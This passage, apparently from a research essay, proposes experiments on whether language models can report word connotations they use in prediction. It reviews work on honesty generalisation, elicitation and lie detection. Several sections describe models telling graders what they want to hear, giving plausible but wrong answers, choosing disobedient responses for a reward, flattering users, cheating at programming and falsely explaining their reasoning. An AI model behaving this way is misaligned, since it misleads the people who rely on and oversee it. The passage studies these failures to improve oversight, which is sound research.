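|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses the connotation and reports it. | Does changing the information inside the model change both scores? |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model has the connotation available and doesn't state it. | Does an easier question help? Does swapping in the activations from "inflict" change the reply? |
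| Yes | No | Yes | The model may be repeating a description it has memorised, or the probe may be missing the information. | Does it also describe words that no dictionary or linguist discusses? |
| Yes | No | No | The model may have only separate links between words, or may fail to retrieve the association when asked. | Does a probe work while the model reads an ordinary sentence? |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model knows about the connotation, but it has little effect in these contexts. | Do other contexts, or the base model, show an effect? |
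| No | Yes | No | The information may be present but unused, or the probe may have learned the task. | Does the probe do as well on the initial word vectors? |
| No | No | Yes | The model may be guessing, agreeing with the question or repeating a description. | Does it say the same about a neutral synonym? |
| No | No | No | There is no sign that the model has learned the connotation. | Does a larger model show it? |

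## Testing with invented words whose connotations no text states

A model that correctly reports a real word's connotations may only be repeating a description from its training text. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2011) note in *Acquisition of conscious and unconscious knowledge of semantic prosody* that dictionary definitions largely leave out semantic prosody. Language lessons and reviews may still describe it.

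Experimenters can ensure that no text describes a word's connotation by inventing the word and writing every passage in which it appears. *WinoDict* (2022) also tested models on invented words, because it is hard to know which words a model has already seen, but its prompts stated what each word meant. A test of connotation would have to let the model learn the word from use alone. It would combine an invented verb with real outcomes, whereas Hauser and Schwarz combined a real verb with an invented outcome, endocrination. No one seems to have published such a test of a language model, so the design below is a proposal.

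### What people learn from a few passages

Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman (2020), in *How emotion is learned*, ran a version of this test with human readers. Native English speakers learned nine invented nouns for neutral things such as tools and kitchen utensils, and each noun appeared only in positive, only in neutral or only in negative passages. In one set of passages, the people using the object to dig a hole were friends planting flowers in the positive version, people working outdoors in the neutral one, and murderers disposing of a body in the negative one. Readers picked up the connotations in two of the three sets.

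From passages like these, a reader may conclude that murderers use the tool, which is a fact about the tool rather than about the word for it. Louw would similarly say that where urchins live is a fact about urchins. Giving two invented words the same literal meaning but placing them among different words would separate what a reader learns about the word from what they learn about the tool.

Dong, Mak and colleagues (2024), in *Learning new words via reading*, came closer to comparing use with report. They had 76 adults read 30 invented adjectives in short narratives, one of which described "a plarous argument" with a friend. Immediately afterwards, the readers chose which of three invented words best completed a new sentence, and picked the one with the right tone 50% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. A day later, they judged whether each word was positive, neutral or negative,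 and were right 42% of the time. The first result resembles a prediction score and the second an answer score, but the day's delay may explain the difference. The readers also chose "negative" only 28% of the time, which lowered their accuracy on the negative words. A model could have a similar bias, so a test needs equal numbers of positive and negative words.

### The design

Suppose "brenk" and "tarvel" both mean "bring about". The model reads many sentences like "The new timetable brenked delays at every station" and "The new timetable tarvelled shorter journeys". None of these sentences is about the verbs themselves. The experiment has three groups of such words.

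| Group | What the model reads | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Use only | Passages in which half the verbs bring about good things and half bad things | The main test |
| Use and description | Similar passages, plus sentences such as "People usually say 'brenk' of unwelcome results" | Shows whether the model can answer once a text has stated the connotation |
| Neutral | Passages with equal numbers of good and bad results | Shows any general leaning towards "good" or "bad" |

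The procedure would be:

1. Measure the prediction and answer scores for every word before training.
2. Train copies of the model on different amounts of text, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 passages per word.
3. Measure the prediction scores again in new contexts, using continuations that never appeared with the word in training and a neutral invented verb in place of "produced".
4. If the words have changed the predictions, ask about them in new conversations that contain none of the passages.

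Invented words can sound pleasant or unpleasant before a model is taught anything about them. Gatti, Raveling and colleagues (2024), in *Valence without meaning*, ask whether you would rather buy a food called "simmy" or "grawp". They had people rate the pleasantness of 1,500 meaningless words, and the ratings from two halves of the group correlated at .59. Waal and Cassani (2025), in *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, fitted a formula to five language models' initial vectors for real words, then used it to predict ratings for the same invented words. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at .33 to .41, but a formula that only counted letters did as well. If "brenk" already sounds unpleasant, a model's correct answer about it proves little. Training a second copy of the model with the roles reversed, so that "brenk" brings good results and "tarvel" bad ones, controls for this. Dong and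 colleagues balanced their words across readers in the same way.

Experimenters also have to decide how much of the model to train. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) describes adding an invented verb to a model's vocabulary with a random initial vector, then training only that vector. The rest of the model, including its ability to answer questions, stays the same. Everything the model learns about "brenk" has to fit into one vector, which it uses both to predict the next word and to read questions, so there is little room for a separately stored description. But a model's knowledge of an ordinary word is spread over many components, so training the whole model would be more realistic.

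The test should also vary how consistently each invented word appears in positive or negative contexts. Snefjella and colleagues made their passages consistently positive, neutral or negative to get a strong effect, and they note that natural contexts are more mixed. In the Reddit comments that Glass analysed, 65% of the things people "cause" were unpleasant. A model that can describe the connotation of an invented verb when its results are bad in every passage might fail when they are bad in only 65% of passages, which is closer to how the real words that motivated the test are used.

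### An example with forty words

Suppose the use-only group has 40 words, 20 with good company and 20 with bad, and the model must choose between "good" and "bad" for each. In this invented result, its predictions favour the right option for 36 words and its answers for 24. A model that guessed would get 20 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(40 × ½ × ½) ≈ 3.16.

The predictions are (36 − 20) / 3.16, or about 5.1, standard deviations above chance. Guessing would do that well about once in ten million tries. The answers are only about 1.3 standard deviations above chance, and guessing would produce 24 or more correct answers about 13% of the time. The 95% interval for the answers' true accuracy runs from about 45% to 74%, so the model might be guessing or reporting many of the connotations.

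Even if the answers were right for all four words the predictions got wrong, 16 words would be right only by prediction and 4 only by answer. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. So the model uses these connotations more reliably than it reports them, though the test can't show whether it reports them at all. Testing about 150 words would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

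### Describing an invented word learned from use

In the closest published experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, invented words that stood for styles of answer. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* describes how they added each word to the model and trained only that word's vector. Each word had 2,100 training examples, which consisted of a question, the request "give me a ~ answer" with the invented word in place of "~", and an answer in that word's style. No example described the style. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word with the model's description in new prompts, and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

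The table shows how much of the difference between the model's normal answers and the training answers each version reproduced.

| Style | Invented word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% |
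| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

The long descriptions worked well on average, which is encouraging for the proposed test, but they combine Gemma's own reports with another model's work. Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma a twelve-question questionnaire and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one prompt. They suspect that Gemma's replies were full of the word "like" and that Gemini inferred the habit from them without Gemma describing it. Even with Gemini's help, the description of this style reproduced only 32% of the effect.

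The model offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for the word that produced answers full of "like". The researchers had started that word's vector from the vector for "single", so the synonyms probably reflect what remained of that vector rather than the word's new use. A connotation experiment should therefore start from random vectors, or from several different words, and check whether the answers depend on the starting point.

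### Stating facts that the training text only implied

Other experiments used existing concepts and tested whether a model could name what scattered examples had in common. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". One of the five was Paris, but no training example identified it, and the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled place. After about 5,000 examples per place, the model gave the right city 56% of the time when asked directly what a label stood for.

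To check that the model wasn't just naming famous cities, Treutlein and colleagues compared its probability for the right answer with its probability for the same answer when they asked about a different label. The connotation test could use the same check by scoring each answer about "brenk" against the connotations of other invented words. Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, and this worked worse on every task. So the trained models probably didn't work out their answers by recalling individual examples when questioned.

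Two of their other tasks resemble the gap between prediction and report more closely. In one, GPT-3.5 learned to imitate two unnamed arithmetic rules, such as subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3. It reproduced the outputs almost perfectly but was poor at picking the two rules from a list, although better than its baseline. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a name may help a model store what it has learned. If so, an invented word would be easier to report on than a nameless pattern.

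In the other task, models learned from individual flips that a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. They were not very accurate when asked for the figure, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin. This difference was enough to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. An experimenter who recorded only the replies about "brenk", and not their probabilities, could miss a weak but real report of this kind.

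GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself but was better at answering new questions about what it had learned. If connotations follow the same pattern, a larger model could report more of them without predicting words any better.

### Describing a tendency or a preference

In those experiments, the hidden fact concerned a city, a coin or a rule. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) instead used a fact about the model itself. They trained models to make choices that showed a tendency, such as always taking the riskier option, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. According to Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, neither the training examples nor the later prompts revealed the tendency. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the answers were mostly structured,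 or consisted of the probability of a chosen word such as "risky", and so were easier to produce than free descriptions. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the ability unreliable in models that haven't been trained to report.

A model could pass this test without examining itself. Atkinson and colleagues cite *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that fine-tuning can work like steering, by adding roughly the same vector to the model's activations each time. A vector that favours risk would change both the model's choices and how it describes itself. Similarly, if the vector for "brenk" gained a component for unpleasantness, that could change both the words the model predicts around "brenk" and the connotation it reports. As with labelling sentiment, such a report would not be introspection, but it would be enough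 for Christiano's trainers.

Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers instead of a label. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 50 example choices for each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute, and chose the option with the higher total

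U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. The weights never appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated the weights behind the models' new choices by logistic regression, and these correlated with the intended weights at .84 and .87. The weights that the models reported correlated with those behind their choices at only .54 and .50, as mentioned earlier, whereas the reports they gave before this training had correlated with the same weights at just .10 and −.01.

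Training on examples of correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to .74 and .75. For preferences that the researchers hadn't installed, the same kind of training raised the correlations from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. In earlier work with people, Plunkett and colleagues found correlations of up to about .80. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the language models were introspecting. Binder and colleagues had tested whether models have privileged access to their future outputs, but not to the weights behind a choice.

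### Do using and reporting share the same machinery?

Atkinson and colleagues adapted this set-up to look for a shared cause inside the model. In the 32-billion-parameter model described earlier, accurate reports appeared long after good choices, so the researchers had an early version that reported badly and a later one that reported well. They trained a small set of additional weights for new characters on top of each version. They then scaled these weights gradually from zero to full strength and estimated how much each one contributed to the change in choices and, separately, to the change in reports.

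In the models that reported well, reports and choices both depended most on the 38th of 64 layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text. In the models that reported badly, reports also depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. The information behind the choices may therefore have entered too late for the parts of the model that would put it into words.

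Because such estimates are approximate, Atkinson and colleagues also ranked the components by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported well needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the full effect. In a separate experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training all the layers produced good choices but inaccurate reports. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate.

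The best available test of whether an answer about "brenk" comes from the same source as the predictions is to rank the trained components by their effect on the words that follow "brenked", switch on only the top few, and ask the model whether the results of brenking are good or bad. If the right answer returns with far fewer components than a random selection would need, predicting and reporting share a source. The method is more reliable for groups of models than for single cases, because the scores of models that reported well overlapped with those of models that reported badly. Within one model, the similarity between the two tasks correlated only weakly (about 0.20) with how accurately the model reported on each of 100 characters. A low similarity is therefore weak evidence that a particular report has a different source.

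### If the predictions succeed and the answers fail

If the model predicts bad results after "brenked" but answers at chance, it may not have understood the question. If it also fails on the described words, the problem is probably the question or the format. A chat model might also reply that "brenk" isn't a word, and the experimenter should count such replies separately from wrong answers.

Another possibility is too little training. Atkinson and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model began to report its preferences accurately only late in training, so an experimenter who stopped as soon as its choices were good would have concluded that it couldn't report them. Training should therefore continue well after the prediction scores level off. Some other models didn't show this delay. In Gemma 4 31B, good reports either appeared at the same time as good choices or didn't appear at all. None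 of the smaller Qwen3 models trained in all their layers learned to report well, although their choices became about as good as the largest model's.

If the model answers correctly about the described words and still fails on the others after the longest training, it probably can't reach the connotation when it answers. The experimenter should also ask whether "brenk" means to bring something about or to prevent it, which no passage states either. This control would make the conclusion much safer, because correct answers about the described words show only that the model can repeat a description. If the model gets the literal meaning right and the connotation wrong, it can report one part of what it learned from use but not the other. Training only the early layers would then show whether it fails because of where it stores the connotation.

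A model that is allowed to reason before it answers could also get the answer right by writing a few sentences with "brenk" and finding that they are all unpleasant. That would be a useful way to get the information out of the model, but the experimenter should score such answers separately, because an outsider reading the same sentences could give the same answer.

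## Training on questions people can check and testing on connotations

If a model uses connotations but doesn't report them, training might teach it to report them. Christiano proposes doing this without training on tone, because nobody could supply the right answers in the cases that worry him.

### The design

Christiano only outlines the experiment in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. A full run could go as follows:

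1. Take a model that predicts both French and English well but has seen few translations.
2. Have bilingual speakers answer questions in English about French grammar and the literal meanings of French words, such as what "défendre" means in a given sentence.
3. Train the model on those answers and leave out every question about tone, which makes tone the held-out category.
4. Ask the trained model about tone, for example whether a speaker seems angry or sad, and have the bilingual speakers grade its replies.

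For single words, the test could use "économe" and "radin". Both describe a person who spends little, but "économe" is approving, like "thrifty", and "radin" is contemptuous, like "stingy". The model would give literal meanings during training, and the judges would later assess whether it could explain the difference in attitude.

Christiano didn't think that grammar, definitions and tone were the best division, and he suggested three others.

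| Split | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| Language | German and Spanish | French |
| Difficulty | Sentences at a first- to eighth-grade reading level | College-level sentences |
| Domain | Fiction and news | Informal dialogue |

These splits test something slightly different from the original design, in which the model has to describe tone after practising only on grammar and definitions. A model that has answered questions about tone in German already knows how to talk about tone, so success in French would show that it can apply this skill to another language.

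Models usually generalise better from a thousand varied categories of question than from three, but Christiano wanted three to five because he thinks the situation that matters has few categories. People can answer some questions quickly, some with careful thought, and some only with a very thorough analysis, which can catch mistakes that even careful people make. They never find the right answers to the hardest questions. Trainers can supply answers only for the first three groups, so models have only three categories to generalise from. Variety within each category may still help, and an experiment could measure how much.

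### Measuring how much carries over

If a model scores 90% on grammar and 72% on tone, tone may just be harder for it. Christiano therefore recommends testing on a single category and comparing models trained on that category with models that weren't. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Accuracy on tone |
|---|---|
| No training on questions (U) | 60% |
| Trained on grammar and definitions (H) | 72% |
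| Trained on grammar, definitions and tone (F) | 84% |

The share of the possible gain that transfers is

(H − U) / (F − U) = (72 − 60) / (84 − 60) = 0.5.

So training without tone produces half as much improvement as training with tone. This ratio is imprecise because it depends on three uncertain scores. With 400 test questions and independent errors, its 95% interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.72, and differences between training runs would widen it further.

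The rise from 60% to 72% may also have little to do with honesty, because any practice at answering questions could help a base model. An experimenter could check this by training another copy on the same questions with wrong answers. If that copy also reached 72%, the accuracy of the training answers would not explain the gain.

The rise to 84%, by contrast, overstates how much the model could gain by reporting what it already knew. As a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out, correct answers about tone also teach the model new things about tone and about what people mean by the word. If 4 of the 24 points came from this new information, the model could have gained only 20 from existing knowledge, and training without tone would have achieved 12 of those 20, or 60%.

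### Telling people what they want to hear

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano contrasts the intended policy, which is to answer honestly, with the instrumental policy, which is to answer well only because good answers score well in training. The simplest version of the instrumental policy is to predict what a human would say. He gives two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy.

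One reason is that the training answers may contain predictable errors. If 2% of them repeat the same textbook mistake, a model that always answers correctly can match at most 98% of the training answers, while a model that predicts what a textbook user would write can match them all. The other reason is that a language model already predicts what people write, so it can reuse that ability to produce the expected answer. To answer honestly, it may have to learn a new way to put its internal representation of tone into words.

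The French exclamation "C'est du propre !" shows how the policies could differ. It literally means that something is clean, but people say it to express disapproval. An English speaker with a dictionary might conclude that the speaker is pleased. An honest model that understood the phrase would say that the speaker disapproves, while a model that predicted the dictionary user's answer would say that the speaker is pleased.

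A wrong answer of this kind wouldn't prove that the model follows the instrumental policy, because training on definitions might have taught it to rely on literal meanings. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by telling the model who will grade the answer. A model that gives the answer the grader wants to hear should switch to "disapproves" when told the grader is a native French speaker, while one that relies on literal meanings should answer "pleased" whoever the grader is.

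Christiano expected the instrumental policy to become a severe problem eventually, but not in systems like GPT-3, so he would expect a failure of his experiment on such a system to have a more ordinary cause. If the experiment succeeded, he would regard the instrumental policy as the main remaining reason for pessimism about generalisation.

### Rewarding plausible and consistent answers

Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough to get good answers in the third, so he proposed also rewarding plausible answers about tone. When the question is whether an author is angry or sad, a grader who knows no French can tell that "'en colère' means 'angry'" is a poor answer. Saying that the word "fin" suggests sadness is the right kind of answer, even if the grader can't tell whether it is true. Rewarding such answers teaches the model what kind of answer to give to a question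 about tone. The model must then either tell the truth about tone or, as Christiano puts it, have "learned how to bullshit effectively".

Graders could also check for consistency by comparing the tone the model reports with the literal meaning of the sentence, or by asking about the same construction in several contexts. In the discussion, Christiano also suggested having the model explain what contributes to tone and judge the tone of English sentences, which the graders can check themselves.

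Some checks could penalise correct answers. Graders who judged tone by literal meaning might mark down a model for saying that "C'est du propre !" expresses disapproval. If their dictionary defined "radin" only as "spending little", they would be more likely to accept "neutral" than "contemptuous" as a description of its tone.

A critic in the same discussion doubted that plausibility training would fix the method, because rewarding plausible answers tends not to ensure that they are correct. The critic expected replies about tone to become much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate. Christiano replied that stricter checks eliminate more and more of the many bad ways to answer a question. Eventually only a few policies would remain, and answering truthfully might be the easiest of them to learn. The critic thought that many would remain, ranging from complete honesty to coherent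 answers that are often wrong. Christiano answered that being fully coherent takes a lot of work, and that a model can hardly manage it without understanding what the words mean to people.

Suppose graders only check whether a model's answers about the tone of French sentences are consistent. A model that swapped approval and disapproval in every answer would pass, because its answers would not contradict one another. The graders could catch it by also asking about English sentences whose tone they know, provided that the model had to translate the French and give both versions the same tone. But a model that always reports the tone of a word-for-word translation would still pass. It would translate "C'est du propre !", which expresses disapproval, as "That's clean!" and say that both sound pleased, and the graders would agree about the English.

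Christiano argued that consistency guarantees a correct answer when that answer follows completely from simpler answers that are correct. The critic thought this condition rarely holds. It doesn't hold for questions about tone, because the literal meanings of the words don't determine the tone.

Later experiments support parts of both positions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that draws answers from a model without human labels, partly by requiring that the answers don't contradict one another. Five people also labelled examples from a task that models do much better than people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the 100 test examples, so consistency alone is weak evidence of truth. But the unsupervised method made more use of the model's abilities than prompting it with human labels did, which supports Christiano's hope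 that consistency can help bring out what a model knows.

The method failed on one task in the same paper. The experimenters decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing connected the model's idea of a good poem with the sun. Consistency can help a model settle on a concept it already associates with the question, but it can't convey a preference that the question doesn't express. Models are probably familiar enough with anger and sadness for the method to work, but they may not be familiar enough with the semantic prosody of "cause".

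In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods, and methods that train on easy questions to improve answers to hard ones. To make the data more realistic, they used datasets in which some other feature was more prominent than truth, the training examples were unbalanced, or some questions had no well-defined answer. No method was reliable under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly. Connotations could present all three difficulties. Whether a word refers to something pleasant may be more prominent than its tone, most ordinary words are roughly neutral, and people disagree about many of the rest.

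An experimenter could test the dispute directly by training four copies of the model: one trained on accurate answers about grammar and definitions, one rewarded for plausible answers about tone, one given both kinds of training, and one given neither. To show who was right, the experimenter would have to measure both how accurate the answers about tone are and how often graders who know no French accept the wrong ones. Suppose that without plausibility training, 28% of the answers about tone are wrong and the graders accept a quarter of those, so 7% of all answers are convincing errors. Suppose that with plausibility training, 22% are wrong but the graders accept nearly all of them, so 20% are convincing errors. The training would have made the model more accurate, as Christiano hoped, but someone relying on the model would miss almost three times as many mistakes.

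### What Christiano and the critic expected

Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. The critic roughly estimated the chance of a negative result at more than 80%, but noted that this depended on what counted as negative. The critic argued that a model that often gave plausible but wrong answers would be unacceptable for important decisions, even if it had improved.

Christiano also set a high standard. He thought that if a method has to keep working as AI systems become more capable, its answers should reflect roughly everything the system knows. The invented transfer of one half would not meet that standard. Another commenter imagined a model that gave incoherent answers 10% of the time under either kind of training. It gave coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time when trained for correctness and 17% of the time when trained only for coherence. Christiano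 said he would tentatively call that a negative result too. The two forecasts are therefore further apart than if he had counted any improvement as success.

They disagreed even more about plausibility training. Christiano thought it more likely than not that, if the combination worked, either plausibility training or training on the other categories would have worked by itself. The critic gave plausibility training alone less than a 1% chance of working, citing cases such as models trained to summarise text for careless raters. Christiano replied that careless raters are also careless about coherence, and that nobody had tried asking several questions about the same text and checking whether the answers agreed.

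They did agree that failure would count against relying on generalisation, but not against scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check answers they couldn't check alone. Christiano also doubted that larger models would fix a failure just by being smarter. In his experiment the model can already use tone to predict text, so a lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the failure.

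### Early tests of transfer

No one seems to have published results from this exact experiment. The closest studies train a model on some subjects and test it on others, but differ from Christiano's design in what they train the model to do.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question to measure how often the model was right. They trained one version only on trivia and another on trivia, arithmetic, programming and LAMBADA, a test of completing stories. The table gives the area under the curve. The last column applies the transfer formula with chance (0.5) as the starting point, because the part of the model that makes these predictions can't make them before training.

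| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 88% |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 49% |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 30% |

Transfer therefore varied widely between subjects, and an average would have hidden this. The score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that neither version trained on, rose from 0.624 with one training subject to 0.752 with four. This is encouraging for experiments with only a few categories. However, the version trained on one subject underestimated its chances on GSM8K, while the version trained on four overestimated them. A model could also do well on such tests partly by judging how hard a question is for anyone, which doesn't require it to report its own knowledge.

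*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining 164, its truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% as rated by an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% as rated by people. They then made the kind of comparison Christiano had recommended, leaving one category of questions out of the training at a time, such as those on specialised subjects like law and health. On the omitted category, the model did nearly as well as one trained on every category.

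The transfer looks almost complete, but the categories are much more alike than grammar and tone are. The questions in every category have a tempting false answer, and Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer. On a different set of misconceptions, people judged 59% of the trained model's answers truthful, compared with 54% before training, a difference well within the margin of error.

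Their control experiment is more worrying for Christiano's design. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions, also with correct answers, lowered truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 39% to 24%. Questions about French grammar and definitions are more like ordinary trivia than like questions about misconceptions, so training on correct answers to them might not teach a model to avoid a plausible false answer about tone.

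Joshi and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognise kinds of writers, including people who are usually right on many subjects, and that training on true answers makes a model write like such a person. As evidence, they trained a small model on arithmetic by invented writers. The model extended a reliable writer's habits to a new operation, but only if the training data included a group of writers who were reliable at everything. If this is how transfer works, a model trained on French grammar might answer like a good French teacher. It would report the connotations that good teachers know about, such as that of "radin", but not those that everyone overlooks.

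In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. They tested 69 changes between training and test material, including changes of language and from easy to hard problems. After training on Python programming, LLaMA-30B chose correctly for 84% of questions about American history, where guessing would give 50%.

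Clymer and colleagues call such results misleading. When an instruction mentioned a reward of $100 for disobeying it, the trained model often chose the disobedient response. Across all the tests, it chose the right response 66% of the time and the response to which the original model assigned a higher probability 70% of the time. Training on a checkable subject may therefore have taught the model to favour responses that resemble human writing, which are usually but not always good.

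Clymer and colleagues also measured transfer with a formula like the one above. They subtract the untrained score from the score after training on other material, then divide by the score achievable by training on the test subject. The invented figures would give (72 − 60) / 84, or 14%, out of a possible 29%. On 15 difficult tests, standard training achieved 4% out of a possible 48%, or about a twelfth of the available gain, and the best method achieved 12%, or a quarter. These results are low partly because the researchers chose tests on which standard training did badly. Larger models did better when the test material was very different from the training material, but on average they did no better when the tests targeted a specific mistake.

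### Honesty training and lie detection in 2026

More recently, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether general training in honesty brings out particular facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, they studied Chinese models that often deny or avoid facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. The researchers trained them on honest answers about unrelated subjects, then asked 90 sensitive questions ten times each. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, the share of relevant facts revealed over the ten answers rose from 26% to 73%.

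The training can't have taught the model those facts, because it didn't mention them. But the improvement may not come from honesty. Training on Alpaca's ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, though by less. Training on answers that the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote to the same chat questions made them less truthful. Further training may just have weakened the censorship, which would not help a model that had never learned to describe tone.

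*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* compares training on true answers with training on false ones more directly. The experimenters trained models to give either true or false answers to questions such as whether a text's author was male or female, then tested them on the same censorship questions to see whether the training transferred. Training on true answers and training on false answers changed the models' behaviour in the same way. So an improvement after honesty training is not enough to show that honesty has transferred.

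In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a model contradicted a belief it had stated earlier, denied an ability it had, changed its answer to please a user or gave a false account of its reasoning. They trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the kinds of lies and holding out the rest. The area under the curve rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out kinds.

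If the models had also started at 0.60 on the unseen kinds, about 29% to 43% of the gain would have transferred. The real share is probably lower, because the trained detectors barely beat untrained models on unseen kinds. Training on a wider mix of lies didn't help. Gains mostly transferred between kinds of lies that were similar on the surface, so training on one kind of denied ability helped with another but not with false explanations.

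Hopkins and colleagues offer several explanations. A model may have no access to the process behind its answer, in which case training can't teach it to report that process. Some of the supposed lies may be automatic reactions to a cue, and a role the model is playing may change what it believes. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them. Only the first explanation clearly applies to connotations. A model that predicts words well but can't use the same information when answering questions would fail for a similar reason, however honest its training had made it.

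*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports better transfer. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer a wide range of questions about its behaviour, such as what it would say next or why it had replied in a certain style. They could check the answers by sampling the model's behaviour or by hiding an instruction that caused the style. They had the model answer in a separate "observer" role and rewarded it only for accuracy about the assistant.

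They then tested it on kinds of misconduct absent from the training, including flattery, lies and cheating at programming. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.864 for a model with general honesty training and 0.776 for the original model when asked directly. Two larger models trained on the same data averaged only 0.684 and 0.647, which fits the idea that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's internal computations. But an outside model that just read the conversations scored 0.828, so the two larger models may also have scored low because they learned badly from the data.

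This training may have transferred better than training on a single question about lying because its questions were varied, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. The observer study also didn't include a model trained on the test categories themselves, so we know that the observer improved but not how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Both studies are about a model's own conduct, whereas Christiano's experiment is about the meaning of a text.

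### Why current chat models don't settle the question

A current chat model can usually answer correctly when asked whether a French sentence sounds angry, but this doesn't fill the empty box in Christiano's grid, because chat training commonly includes tasks that involve tone, such as identifying the sentiment of a review, softening an email or explaining an insult. The model's success therefore resembles the 84% in the invented example, and there is no way to find the figure that corresponds to the 72%.

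Starting from a base model solves only part of the problem. Web text contains language lessons and forum discussions about what French phrases suggest, and some developers add instruction data to the later stages of pretraining. A base model may also have been trained on so many translations that French is no longer a separate language for it in the way Christiano intended.

A failure would be more informative than a success. If a model's predictions clearly used a connotation but the model still couldn't report it after all this exposure, lack of practice would be a less likely explanation. But developers rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to know how much practice a model has had.

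### What a valid run would need

The experimenter has to control both the training text and the questions. OLMo 2's training text is public, so the experimenter could at least search it for discussions of tone. A stricter approach would be to train a new model on text without those discussions. That model may not understand what "tone" means, so the experimenter would have to either use plausibility training to explain the question or allow questions about English tone and hold out only those about French.

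The permitted categories can also leak answers. French dictionaries mark some words as pejorative, so training definitions would have to leave out such labels. Otherwise the model would learn the connotation of "radin" from the category that was supposed to exclude it. Since no filter is perfect, some test words should be invented.

A good comparison would include these copies of the same model, with the same number of training examples wherever possible:

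- no training on questions
- correct answers about grammar and definitions
- wrong answers to the same questions
- correct answers plus rewards for plausible and consistent replies about tone
- correct answers about grammar, definitions and tone

The experimenter should then repeat the comparison with grammar left out of training, and again with definitions left out, because Kadavath and colleagues found that transfer can depend heavily on which subject is missing.

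Several bilingual judges should grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and mark the questions on which they disagree. Graders who know no French should separately record which answers they find convincing. Prediction scores for the same French words would show whether each copy still uses their connotations after training. Without these scores, researchers couldn't tell a copy that had lost an association from one that still used it but failed to report it.

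One more condition could use the method from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. An experimenter could train a copy of the model on questions about its own predictions, such as whether it is more likely to write "table" or "chair" after a certain sentence, and check the answers against its probabilities. None of the questions would involve tone. If this copy then described "économe" and "radin" better than a copy trained on grammar and definitions, practice at reporting its own predictions would have helped more than practice at answering textbook questions.
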